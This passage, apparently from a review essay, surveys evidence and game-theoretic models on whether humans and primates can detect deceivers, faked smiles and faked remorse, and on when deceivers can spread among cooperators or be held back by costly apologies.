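|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six experiments combined | about 700 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

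If people in Frank's model expect cooperation from 60% of defectors, a ratio of 2.19 means they expect it from about 77% of cooperators. In a population with 100 of each type, 77 cooperators and 60 defectors would then look trustworthy, while 23 cooperators and 40 defectors would not. If the members of each group pair up among themselves, a cooperator gets a cooperative partner 52% of the time and a defector does 48% of the time. With Frank's payoffs of 4, 0, 6 and 2, cooperators earn 2.07 on average and defectors earn 3.93, compared with 2 and 4 under random pairing.

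People can predict strangers' behavior better than chance, but not nearly well enough to protect cooperators in this model. The calculation allows only one short meeting, whereas people who know each other for years have many more chances to notice clues. There is little evidence on acquaintances. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, but those in the first study by Sparks and colleagues were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

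The six results also vary far more than chance would explain, so accuracy must depend on the circumstances. Sparks and colleagues point out that the one clear failure had the largest groups, which suggests that group size may matter, but the evidence comes from a single experiment. They left out players who openly said they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Including these players would have raised the accuracy, but they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

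Another weakness is that the players may have cooperated to protect their reputations. They were students at the same university who had just talked face to face, so they may have half expected to meet again, whatever the experimenter told them. Frank's honest person cooperates even when nobody could punish cheating, and these experiments can't separate that kind of cooperation from concern for reputation.

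People seem to lose the ability to spot defectors when nobody has mentioned a game beforehand. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for 10 minutes in same-sex groups of three and then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. About two thirds of the choices were cooperative. The students earned a dollar for each correct guess about how the others had treated them, and they got 109 out of 206 right, compared with 108 expected by chance.

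Other people watched the conversations on video. Seventy viewers who learned of the game only afterwards got 228 of 409 guesses right, a borderline result compared with the 210 expected by chance. Thirty-five viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance. The judges also didn't agree with one another about who would cooperate, so they can't all have been relying on the same misleading sign.

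The students may have failed partly because they had already made their own choices. In 87% of cases, they expected the other person to do what they had done, and some may have been justifying their own defection. Because the game came as a surprise, nobody had a plan to cheat that could be detected during the conversation. But Frank's signs are supposed to reveal a lasting disposition, which should also show in a casual chat. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against Frank's theory than against people's ability to detect lies. Manson and colleagues note that when players discuss an announced game, the task becomes catching liars. Players may then be judging the promises as much as the faces.

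More recent evidence suggests that faces alone add little to people's ability to predict who will cooperate. Researchers filmed 94 players in the seconds before they chose whether to split some money with a partner or try to take all of it, and in 2021 and 2022 they paid 422 people recruited online to guess the choices. The guessers expected cooperation from 60% of those who cooperated and from 55% of those who didn't. Seeing a photograph or a silent clip of two or three seconds helped them guess a player's first choice no more than reading whether the player was a man or a woman. Women had cooperated 86% of the time and men 61%, and the guessers expected women to cooperate more. Guesses about the second round improved once people learned what the players had done in the first. The main weakness is that the players sat alone at a computer, with nobody present to win over.

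Frank's theory also requires people to act on their correct guesses when they choose partners. *We can see inside* doesn't test this, because the players couldn't refuse a game. Sparks and colleagues asked players afterwards whom they would prefer for another game. There were hints that these preferences were linked to the players' guesses, but no money depended on the answers.

### Smiles, blushes and tears

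A polite smile uses only the muscles that raise the corners of the mouth. A Duchenne smile also uses the muscles around the eyes, which most people find hard to contract on command. This should make it the best candidate for an expression that fits Frank's theory.

In one trust game, players trusted 68% of the partners photographed smiling and 55% of those photographed with a neutral expression. This shows only that a smile is worth faking. To find out whether smiles are honest, researchers have to compare them with what the smilers do next.

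In *Honest signaling in trust interactions*, Centorrino, Djemaï and colleagues asked 84 people in Toulouse to record two clips of about 15 seconds each, trying to persuade a viewer to trust them with money. In Lyon, 198 people watched clips and decided whether to send a stake of 4 or 8 euros. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent. With the smaller stake, the person in the clip could keep all 12 euros, return the original 4, or split the money equally by returning 6.

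Viewers were more willing to send money to people whose smiles they rated as genuine, and those people returned more on average. This is some of the best evidence for Frank's view, because the people in the clips knew that a viewer's trust was worth money. However, viewers rated the smile only after deciding whether to send the money, so someone who had already decided to trust a person may have seen the smile more favourably. This bias can't explain why people with convincing smiles returned more, but the ratings may partly reflect something else in the clip, such as a friendly voice.

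The same people smiled more convincingly when 8 euros were at stake than when 4 were. An earlier version of the paper, *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011), interprets this as a sign that a convincing smile takes mental effort, which people make when the reward is large enough. It also suggests that people smile more easily when they have more to share. Smiles can be informative on average under either explanation, but under the first, a faker with a lot to gain also has a strong incentive to make the effort.

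Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues (2012) studied the smiles of 158 participants as they promised to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to keep the promise than those who showed contempt, whether or not the smile involved the eyes, as a Duchenne smile does. If an ordinary smile predicts cooperation as well as a Duchenne smile, the difficulty of producing a smile can't be what makes it honest. Perhaps few people bothered to fake one, since defecting on a cooperator earned only $2 more than cooperating. Most of these experiments also use small sums, which a practised deceiver might not think worth the trouble.

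Blushing is harder to produce at will, so it is a better candidate for an honest sign. Corine Dijk and colleagues (2011) had people play a prisoner's dilemma against a virtual opponent who defected, then showed them a photograph of the opponent with or without a blush. People trusted the blushing opponent more. Because the opponent wasn't real, the experiment couldn't test whether people who blush go on to behave better.

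Tears may be honest for a different reason. Küster suggests in *Hidden tears and scrambled joy* that they could work as a handicap, because they blur the crier's vision. A handicap keeps a signal honest only if it hinders fakers more than sincere people, and blurred vision hinders a false mourner about as much as a real one. The idea works better in a conflict, where someone secretly preparing to attack or run away needs clear eyesight more than someone who has really given up.

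Küster also questions the assumption behind the search for such signs. According to a theory associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, each basic emotion has its own built-in expression. Culture teaches people to mask it, but traces of the real feeling leak out, and a trained observer can see them. Küster replies that selection should have removed such leaks because they would often have harmed people, for example by showing a rival that they were afraid. People would have done better with a loose link between feeling and facial expression, which they could strengthen or weaken to suit the situation.

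Küster reviews decades of research that found only weak connections between what people say they feel and what their faces and bodies do. Very few people are good at catching liars from their behaviour, and on one test of reading other people's thoughts and feelings, participants scored an average of 6.9 out of 32. Küster thinks that people may seem to be poor readers of emotion because the people they are reading are equally skilful at sending emotional signals.

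The loose link between feeling and display is a problem for the red-beard argument, in which one emotion produces both the sign and the cooperation, because it makes the sign easier to fake. But some link remains, and observers judge very expressive people more accurately. Küster also expects people to show their feelings reliably when they have no reason to hide them, as when an infant depends on its mother. Faking would bring the least benefit in those relationships.

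### Do people who lack remorse fake it better?

The average participant in these experiments is a student with an ordinary conscience, and a population's best fakers may be much better at faking emotion. People with strong psychopathic traits are an obvious group to study, since many of them seem to feel little remorse but have reason to fake it. Psychologists commonly divide these traits into factor 1, which covers shallow emotion, lack of remorse and manipulation, and factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

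In 2015, Canadian psychologists published three studies of faked emotion. They began with fear, which people with psychopathic traits seem to feel less strongly, and asked 31 prisoners, 50 men from the surrounding community and 40 male students to copy a photograph of a frightened face. The researchers coded the muscle movements in each attempt, and other students rated how genuine it looked. Among the prisoners and community men together, those who scored higher on callous and manipulative traits produced more accurate expressions (a correlation of 0.31) and more convincing ones (0.32). The students showed much the same pattern. Correlations of this size mean that the traits account for about a tenth of the differences in performance. The task was also far from real deception, because the men only had to copy an expression in front of them.

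The researchers then filmed 45 male students telling true stories about something they had done and pretending to be sorry for it, with lottery tickets as a reward for success. Another 72 students rated the performances without knowing that the remorse was false. Overall psychopathy scores were unrelated to the ratings (−0.01), and factor 1 alone had only a weak relation to them (0.14), which could easily be chance. A clear result appeared only when the researchers adjusted each factor for the other. Factor 1 was then associated with more convincing remorse (0.42) and factor 2 with less convincing remorse (−0.32).

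The adjustment compares people who are equally impulsive but differ in the factor 1 traits. Viewers can't make that adjustment, and in this sample people's total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how sorry they seemed. The questionnaire measured factor 1 by fearlessness, resistance to stress and social influence. Someone can have all three and still feel remorse, so the result may show that confident people perform better on camera.

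The last study is the weakest of the three. Seventy students watched videos of four violent offenders faking remorse, one for each combination of high and low scores on the two factors. The two men with high factor 1 scores seemed much more genuine than the other two. But with only four videos, the effect of the men's scores can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them, such as how well they told a story or what they had done. More viewers would make the ratings of these four men more precise but wouldn't show anything about other offenders. The man who seemed most genuine had high scores on both factors, although among the students who faked remorse, higher factor 2 scores had gone with less convincing performances.

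Neither remorse study included anyone who was really sorry, so they can't show whether faked remorse was as convincing as real remorse. On average, viewers rated the false remorse slightly below the middle of the scale, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 for the students and 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7 for the offenders. In the study by Manson and colleagues, students expected more cooperation from partners with higher factor 1 scores, a further hint that psychopathic traits can help people seem trustworthy. But this result also appeared only after a statistical adjustment, this time for the students' own choices. Together, the studies make it plausible that some callous people are skilled at faking, but they don't establish that psychopathic people are generally better at it.

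### Judging the person as well as the display

People still pay attention to remorse, even if some can fake it and few can spot the fakes. To explain this, *Emotional Vigilance* (Dezecache and Mercier, 2024) treats emotional displays as signals that people evolved to use in their own interests. Such signals last only if the people who respond to them also benefit on average. The paper proposes that humans have evolved ways to evaluate a display and the person making it, which reduce the risk of being fooled. Dezecache and Mercier call this emotional vigilance, by analogy with the "epistemic vigilance" people apply to what others tell them.

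Vigilance involves judging whether the other person means well and whether their emotions are a good guide to the situation. A colleague who panics at every email is sincere, but his panic is weak evidence that something is wrong. With remorse, the main doubt is usually about intentions. An apology made before anyone has noticed the offence is more credible than one made after the culprit has been caught, even if the two look identical.

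A small calculation shows how an imperfect sign can stay useful. Suppose that 80% of people who are really sorry show convincing remorse, and that 40% of those who aren't can fake it. The same tearful apology should then have a very different effect depending on who makes it:

| Who apologises | Chance of sincerity before the apology | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| An old friend | 90% | 95% |
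| A stranger | 50% | 67% |
| A known cheat | 10% | 18% |

The display is equally easy to fake in all three cases. A known cheat gains little from faking it because of his record, and each discovered lie moves a person further down the table. Fakers therefore do best among people who know nothing about them.

The experiments partly fit this picture. The people who guessed players' choices online improved when they learned what the players had done before, so they do take a person's record into account. But people don't seem very vigilant towards strangers. A smile in a photograph raised trust by 13 percentage points, and a blush helped an opponent who had just defected. These responses might be reasonable where most strangers are honest and the sums are small. To show whether people become more careful when they should, experiments would need to vary both the stakes and the other person's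 apparent motives.

### Liars who believe themselves

A deceiver can also avoid detection by believing his own story. He then doesn't have to keep the truth out of it, watch how the listener is reacting or control his nerves. Trivers theorized that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others in this way.

Centorrino and colleagues describe something similar in job interviews. Candidates can rarely smile convincingly on demand, so they pay close attention to the interviewer and try to be agreeable until the smile comes naturally. They change how they feel to get the expression they want, though they aren't exactly lying to themselves. Someone who needs to look sorry could do the same by dwelling on the harm he has done until he feels bad.

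The main objection to Trivers's theory comes from research on lie detection. If listeners can hardly tell lies from the truth, a liar gains little by hiding signs that they would mostly miss anyway, and the false belief he holds may lead him into bad decisions. William von Hippel and Trivers replied in 2011 that laboratory studies make lying too easy, because the lies matter little and the listeners are strangers who can't ask questions. A spouse or business partner has more to go on. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since poor detection could mean either that self-deception isn't needed or that it works very well.

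Some direct evidence supports the theory. In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave people a difficult test and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more overconfident, even in private estimates that they had a financial reason to get right. The researchers then raised some participants' confidence with partly random feedback, which made them more persuasive face to face. But the experiments only tested confidence about a test score, and only over a short time.

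If people can deceive themselves into feeling remorse, looking for signs of faking would be less useful. Even a perfect reader of emotions would believe a thief who works himself into real tears every time he is caught, and would have to look at whether he steals again.

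## When can deceivers spread among cooperators?

Whether deceivers spread through a population depends on how many of them go undetected, how much they give up to deceive, and whether they become easier to spot as they become more common. McNally and Jackson model these factors in a game between conditional cooperators, open defectors and deceivers. The deceivers always defect but hide it, for example by waiting until nobody is looking, lying about what they did last time or apologising without meaning it.

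Helping still costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, and *s* is still the share of interactions in which a conditional cooperator helps an open defector by mistake. Deception adds two parameters:

- *d* is the cost of deceiving, which a deceiver pays in every round.
- *q* is the chance that a conditional cooperator fails to recognise a deceiver.

A deceiver can get help in two ways. Either the deception works, or it fails and the cooperator makes the ordinary mistake of helping a defector anyway. The chance of one or the other is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, which equals *q* + *s* − *qs*. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, the average payoffs per round are:

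- conditional cooperator: (*b* − *c*)*x* − *c*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*y* − *csz*
- deceiver: *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*x* − *d*
- open defector: *bsx*

Suppose that almost everyone is a conditional cooperator. Then *x* is close to 1, the other shares are close to 0, and cooperators earn *b* − *c*. A few deceivers will spread if they earn more than that:

*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

The condition can be rearranged as *c* − *d* > *b*(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*). The left side is what a deceiver saves by deceiving instead of helping, and the right side is the help it loses because some cooperators see through the deception.

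Take McNally and Jackson's illustrative values again (*b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2). If deceiving costs 0.2, the outcome for a rare deceiver depends on *q* as follows:

| Chance of fooling a cooperator (*q*) | How often cooperators help the deceiver | Deceiver earns | Cooperators earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 1.06 | 1.00 |

At *q* = 0.5 the deceivers die out. At *q* = 0.8 they start with a lead of only 0.06, but it grows as they spread, because cooperators waste more help on them. Once cooperators fall below about 21% of the population, there are too few people left to fool for deception to be worthwhile, and open defectors earn more than deceivers. When the cooperators are gone, deceivers earn −0.2 and open defectors earn 0, so open defectors take over and nobody helps anybody.

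Deceivers eliminate the conditional cooperators who were keeping open defectors out, and then die out themselves. Open defectors could not have eliminated these cooperators alone, because the cooperators usually recognise them.

In this model, liars with a fixed chance of success can never become a lasting minority. They either fail to spread or cause the cooperation they exploit to collapse. This is less obvious than the paper's main conclusion, that liars exploit cooperators, which a commentary in The Conversation called "awfully obvious".

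### When lying gets harder as it spreads

Real populations seem to contain both honest people and liars, so the model so far must be missing something. McNally and Jackson let deception work less well as it spreads, with *q* equal to 1 minus the deceivers' share. The first deceiver then fools everyone and earns *b* − *d* = 1.3, while the cooperators earn 1.0, so deceivers can always begin to spread.

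In a population of only cooperators and deceivers, *q* is the same as the cooperators' share *x*. With the numbers above, a deceiver's payoff minus a cooperator's comes to

0.8*x*² − 0.4*x* + 0.1 − *d*

With *d* = 0.2, this is zero when *x* is about 0.68. If there are more cooperators than that, deceivers earn more and spread. If there are fewer, cooperators earn more and recover. The population therefore settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both earn about 0.56, compared with 1.0 when everyone cooperated. Open defectors would earn only 0.20, so they can't spread.

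The average member loses 0.44, but only about 0.06 of that is payoff that deceivers give up in order to deceive. The rest is lost because deceivers don't help others and cooperators don't help the deceivers they recognise.

Changing the cost of deceiving, and starting each time from a population of cooperators, gives these mixtures:

| Cost of deceiving (*d*) | Cooperators | Deceivers | Everyone earns | An open defector would earn |
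|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 36% | 64% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.27 |

Any single deceiver would benefit if lying cost it less, but when the cost falls for all deceivers, they become so common that their own payoffs fall too. Below a cost of 0.05, deceivers get higher payoffs than cooperators whatever the proportions, so the two cannot coexist. The cooperators disappear, and open defectors then replace the deceivers, as before.

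Deceivers can also become too common when helping takes a lot from the helper. If *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while *d* stays at 0.2, the deceivers' share rises from 32% to 46%. If *c* rises to 0.7, deceivers and cooperators would balance at 62.5% deceivers, but at that point a deceiver gets 0.08 and an open defector gets 0.11, so open defectors invade and cooperation ends.

Whether a mixture of cooperators and deceivers can last also depends on how often cooperators mistakenly help known defectors. If they do so 30% of the time instead of 20%, the lowest cost of deceiving that allows a mixture rises from 0.05 to about 0.11, because cooperators who keep helping people they have recognised as cheats can't recover when cheats are common. If they do so only 10% of the time, a mixture can survive even when the cost is close to zero.

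These results depend on the rule for *q*, which McNally and Jackson chose for simplicity and didn't estimate from data. The rule makes cooperators completely gullible when there are no deceivers, which guarantees that the first deceivers succeed. If cooperators were always a little suspicious, so that even the first deceiver fooled them less than 75% of the time, deceivers could not invade at *d* = 0.2. Deceivers can last as a minority only if deception works very well when it is rare and clearly less well when it is common.

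### Do more cooperative primates deceive more?

McNally and Jackson predicted from the mixture that species deceive more often when they cooperate in more ways, because each new way of cooperating gives deceivers something new to exploit. They tested this on 24 primate species, including 4 apes, 10 Old World monkeys and 7 New World monkeys.

Each species got one point for each of three kinds of cooperation: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. The records of deception came mainly from a catalogue by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, who had asked primate researchers for cases in which an animal gained by using normal behaviour in a way likely to mislead another. McNally and Jackson added cases from later publications. Their analysis accounted for the species' evolutionary relationships, the relative size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain that is especially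 large in primates) and the number of papers about each species.

More cooperative species had higher rates of recorded deception. Among free-ranging animals, each extra point for cooperation was associated with an increase of 0.96 in the logarithm of one plus the deception rate (standard error 0.34, *p* = 0.010). If the logarithm is natural, one plus the rate was about 2.6 times as high for each extra point. With captive animals included, the coefficient was 0.72 (*p* = 0.005). Neocortex size had no clear effect in either analysis, although Byrne and a colleague had earlier found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more.

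Almost all of these records are anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson describe the result as initial support for their hypothesis. An observer who expects cunning from a species may see more of it. Scoring a form of cooperation as present or absent also treats a species that shares food once a year the same as one that shares it every day.

Another problem is that much primate deception has little to do with cooperation. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* recounts how a chimpanzee heard an aggressive challenger coming up behind him and moved his lips and face to get rid of his fear grin before turning round. He was hiding an emotion, but from a rival rather than a cooperative partner. In a more systematic study, *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) examined macaques that use distance to conceal mating. These animals weren't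 posing as cooperators either.

The correlation could therefore have another cause. Animals that interact more have more chances both to cooperate and to deceive, and observers have more chances to notice. As a sharper test, McNally and Jackson suggest checking whether deception is more frequent where cooperators give up more to help. The model predicts this pattern, with deceivers rising from 32% to 46%, and differences in sociability would not explain it so easily.

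### Deceivers who are never caught

In McNally and Jackson's mixture, deceivers are rarer when deceiving reduces a player's payoff more. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, found that a larger reduction can also make deceivers more common. They placed the same three types on a square grid, where each player interacts only with its four neighbours and tends to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

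Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1 + *r* and leaves the cooperator with −*r*, so a larger *r* makes defecting more tempting. Conditional cooperators recognise an open defector with probability *p*, and then neither player gets anything. They never recognise a deceiver, whose disguise lowers its payoff by γ.

Szolnoki and Perc first set the temptation to defect at a moderate *r* = 0.3 and let cooperators recognise every open defector (*p* = 1). When deception had a low cost, cooperators, deceivers and open defectors all survived. As the cost rose, deceivers became more common and open defectors declined until they died out. Further increases in the cost then reduced the number of deceivers, and above about 0.4 only cooperators survived.

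The explanation is a cycle like the game of rock, paper, scissors:

- Cooperators displace open defectors, because they help one another and refuse to help them.
- Deceivers displace cooperators, who always fall for the disguise.
- Open defectors displace deceivers, because neither type gets anything from the other and only the deceivers pay for a disguise.

The deceivers' main rivals are the open defectors. When deceit reduces their fitness more, deceivers replace cooperators more slowly. More cooperators then survive, and they displace open defectors who would otherwise have replaced the deceivers.

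The payoffs show the same effect without a grid. Suppose that players meet at random, *r* = 0.3 and *p* = 1. Open defectors earn nothing, so the three types are in balance when cooperators and deceivers also earn nothing. This requires cooperators to make up γ/(1 + *r*) of the population and deceivers to make up γ/(*r*(1 + *r*)).

| Cost of deceit (γ) | Cooperators | Deceivers | Open defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
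| 0.1 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 33% |

At equilibrium, doubling the cost doubles the deceivers' share. But a randomly mixed population doesn't stay at this equilibrium, because under the replicator equation any small departure grows into wider and wider swings. On a grid, the types meet only along local borders, so a type that is declining in one place can be spreading in another, and all three types survive.

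Better detection of open defectors doesn't always help cooperators. With γ = 0.2, raising *p* eventually reduces the number of open defectors, but deceivers take their place and the cooperators' share hardly changes. When the temptation is stronger (*r* = 0.7), cooperators can take over the grid at an intermediate *p* but lose ground to deceivers at a higher *p*. At the intermediate value, open defectors last long enough to drive out the deceivers, and cooperators then defeat the open defectors.

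Two assumptions separate these results from McNally and Jackson's. The first is that deceivers are perfectly disguised. Szolnoki and Perc point out that if cooperators could also recognise deceivers, the cost of deceit would only be a disadvantage. The second is that the population lives on a grid, which lets cooperation return after it has collapsed. In McNally and Jackson's example, a few cooperators among open defectors do worse than the defectors because they sometimes help by mistake. They do better only if they make up more than 12.5% of the population. On a grid, cooperators in a small cluster interact mostly with each other, so the cluster can grow.

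Space matters much less in the model in Hartvigsen's *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026). Players use tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move, but they must rely on what the partner reports. Each player has an inherited probability of telling the truth. Populations that began as half cooperators and half defectors became truthful cooperators if this probability started at 0.75, and lying defectors if it started at 0.65. Of the five factors Hartvigsen varied, whether players met neighbours or random opponents made the least difference.

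Liars also do surprisingly well in Hartvigsen's model. Truthful cooperators score 24 a round, lying defectors 20, and players who simply defect on each other 8. Lying defectors score this well, and are stable, because they believe one another's lies. Each one exploits a fooled partner in four of its eight games and is fooled into helping in the other four. McNally and Jackson's deceivers, by contrast, never help anyone, so a population of them has a negative payoff.

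### Which strategies are allowed?

Results can also change when a modeller adds strategies that seemed too odd to include. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which players either stay silent or announce that they intend to cooperate. The announcement is free and not binding. A strategy specifies whether to announce, how to treat partners who announced, and how to treat partners who didn't, which gives eight strategies; an earlier version of the model had only four. A deceiver in this game announces cooperation and always defects. The model lowers the payoff of strategies that involve this kind of calculation, but not of simple ones, such as staying silent and always defecting.

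On a grid with a fairly strong temptation to defect, deceivers thrived only when the payoff deduction for reasoning was moderate. At a deduction of 0.1, the population went through the same cycle that Szolnoki and Perc found, and cooperation was low. At 0.02, seven strategies coexisted and kept cooperation higher. At 0.18, the deduction was too large for deceivers to compete, and cooperation recovered. Song and colleagues call the range between these low and high deductions a "valley of deception".

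When the temptation was weak, cooperation depended partly on a strategy that the four-strategy version had left out. These "suspicious" cooperators never announce anything, and they cooperate with silent partners but defect on those who make announcements. They exploit people who cooperate with everyone. Open defectors then exploit the suspicious cooperators, and conditional cooperators displace the open defectors. In populations without a grid, however, defection won under most conditions, as it does in McNally and Jackson's model when deceivers have a high, fixed chance of success.

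Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, went further by allowing individuals to have any preferences. Each individual also has a level of cleverness, and higher levels take more resources to maintain. When two individuals meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she knows exactly what the other wants and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if they are equally clever, they see each other's preferences and each makes the best reply to what the other does.

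Even though deception could hardly be more powerful here, Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games only efficient behaviour can be stable, meaning behaviour that gives the two players the largest possible total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this is mutual cooperation. To see why, imagine a population in which everyone defects. A few mutants who defected on everyone else but cooperated with one another would lose nothing and sometimes gain, so they would spread. Economists call this the secret handshake argument.

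In Heller and Mohlin's model, mutants recognise one another perfectly whenever nobody is deceiving anyone. McNally and Jackson's model has no such mutants, only cooperators who make mistakes, so universal defection is stable there.

Only efficient behaviour can be stable, but it isn't always stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no larger than the "effective cost of deception". This is the lowest ratio, across all levels of cleverness, of the cost of being that clever to the chance of deceiving the simplest kind of opponent.

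With the numbers used earlier, defecting on a cooperator gains 0.5. If the only form of cleverness available costs 0.2 and works half the time, its effective cost is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so deceivers spread. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers with the same cost and chance of success died out, earning 0.7 while cooperators earned 1.0. The results differ because Heller and Mohlin's deceiver finds out whether her trick has worked before she acts, and cooperates if it hasn't. McNally and Jackson's deceivers defect regardless and lose the help of everyone who sees through them, so they need to fool cooperators more than 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a deceiver who can back out.

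If deceiving carries a large enough fitness penalty for cooperation to be stable, nobody deceives, and everyone has the lowest level of cleverness because being clever brings no advantage when everyone cooperates. If the penalty is too small, the population has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that it would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and a mixture of clever and less clever people who treat one another badly.

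The stability of cooperation also depends heavily on how well people can see one another's preferences. Heller and Mohlin found that if players who aren't being deceived sometimes learn nothing about their partner, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is never stable, however large the fitness penalty for deception. This is so even though efficient behaviour is still the only candidate for stability. The result seriously limits how far the theorem applies to people, since strangers in experiments predict one another's choices only a little better than chance.

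### Deception without cooperation

Cooperators in these models can gain by trusting the right partner. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, removed that benefit to study pure conflict. A sender tosses a coin, sees the result and reports it to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins by getting the coin right, and otherwise the sender wins. Lying carries no penalty, and players never change roles.

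When most receivers are believers, liars do well and spread. Once most senders lie, receivers do better by disbelieving, so disbelief spreads. Telling the truth then misleads most receivers, so honest senders become more common, and believers follow. In the replicator equation, which treats the population as infinitely large, this cycle repeats forever around a point where half the senders lie and half the receivers believe what they are told.

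In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies. Vieira and Fontanari simulated players who copy more successful players in the same role, and are more likely to do so when the difference in payoff is larger. If senders have twice as much at stake as receivers, a sender who sees another sender win where he lost always copies him, while a receiver in the same position copies only half the time. The senders therefore change faster and tend to be the first to settle on a single strategy. Receivers then learn to believe them if they all tell the truth, or to disbelieve them if they all lie. Receivers win either way, because a coin has only two sides and a consistent lie therefore reveals the right one. The side with less at stake usually wins, and this becomes practically certain as populations grow.

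Vieira and Fontanari take this as a warning to deceivers that subtle, low-risk manipulation works better in the long run than high-stakes lies. That is a lot to conclude from a model in which senders can copy strategies but never invent them. The receivers' victory is permanent only because no sender can rediscover lying once the last liar has gone. A sender who tried it again would face a population that believes everything it hears.

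## Can guilt survive when apologies can be faked?

Between two grim-trigger players, one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. If each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, about a third of 20-round partnerships will contain at least one accident. An apology could save the partnership if the partner believed it, but a player who defected on purpose can make the same apology.

Rosenstock and O'Connor studied this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gets 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Four other numbers describe the situation:

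- *n* is the chance that another round follows.
- *a* is the chance that a player does the opposite of what they intended.
- *p* is the chance that a victim believes a faker's apology. Victims always believe sincere ones.
- *k* is what an apology costs the person who makes it, for example in gifts or self-punishment.

The table lists the five strategies and what each earns in total from a guilt-prone partner. The figures come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, with *n* = 0.95 (20 rounds on average), *a* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.95.

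| Strategy | Behaviour | Earns if *k* = 0 | Earns if *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-prone | Plays grim trigger, but apologises after defecting and forgives those who apologise | 39.8 | 39.7 |
| Faker | Always defects and always apologises | 40.4 | 32.5 |
| Grim trigger | Never apologises or forgives | 35 | 35 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Always means to cooperate, but never apologises | 33.5 | 33.5 |
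| Open defector | Always defects and never apologises | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Despite accidental slips, guilt-prone players earn almost the 40 each that two players who never slipped would earn. Unconditional cooperators do worse because they don't apologise for their slips, so their guilt-prone partners stop cooperating with them. When apologies are free, only fakers earn more than guilt-prone players.

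Deducting 0.4 from a player's payoff for each apology reverses this, although the deduction is the same for both types. In 20 rounds, a guilt-prone player defects by accident 0.2 times on average and loses 0.08 to apologies, while a faker defects 19.8 times and loses 7.9. If Bob, the cupcake thief, is really sorry, one apology lets him keep his job for years, but if he plans to steal again tomorrow, he will need to apologise again after the next cupcake.

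Each apology may also cost fakers more, because victims demand more from people whose remorse looks doubtful. One line of the paper mistakenly gives guilt-prone players the higher cost, but the explanation that follows and the simulations both make the cost at least as high for fakers. The appendix doesn't resolve the inconsistency because its formulas use a single cost for both types.

### How much must an apology cost?

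A few fakers can't spread among guilt-prone players if guilt-prone players earn more from each other than fakers earn from them. With equal costs, the formulas in the appendix reduce this condition to

*k* > 2(1 − *n*)/(1 − *rn*) − 1

Here *r* = *p* + *a* − *pa*, which is the chance that a guilt-prone player who was cooperating with a faker will go on cooperating in the next round. With *a* = 0.01, the smallest cost that keeps fakers out is:

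| Chance that a fake works (*p*) | 10 rounds on average | 20 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none needed | none needed |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | none needed |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If fakes always work, an apology must lower the apologiser's payoff by at least 1 for guilt to survive, because that is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating (3 instead of 2). But the required loss falls quickly once victims detect even a few fakes. Longer partnerships favour guilt because a faker who succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of fooling the same partner 20 times in a row.

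The other strategies are less of a threat. Guilt-prone players can keep out open defectors as long as *n* is above about 0.5, or two rounds on average. A population of fakers isn't stable, because open defectors within it cheat just as much without giving up any payoff to apologize.

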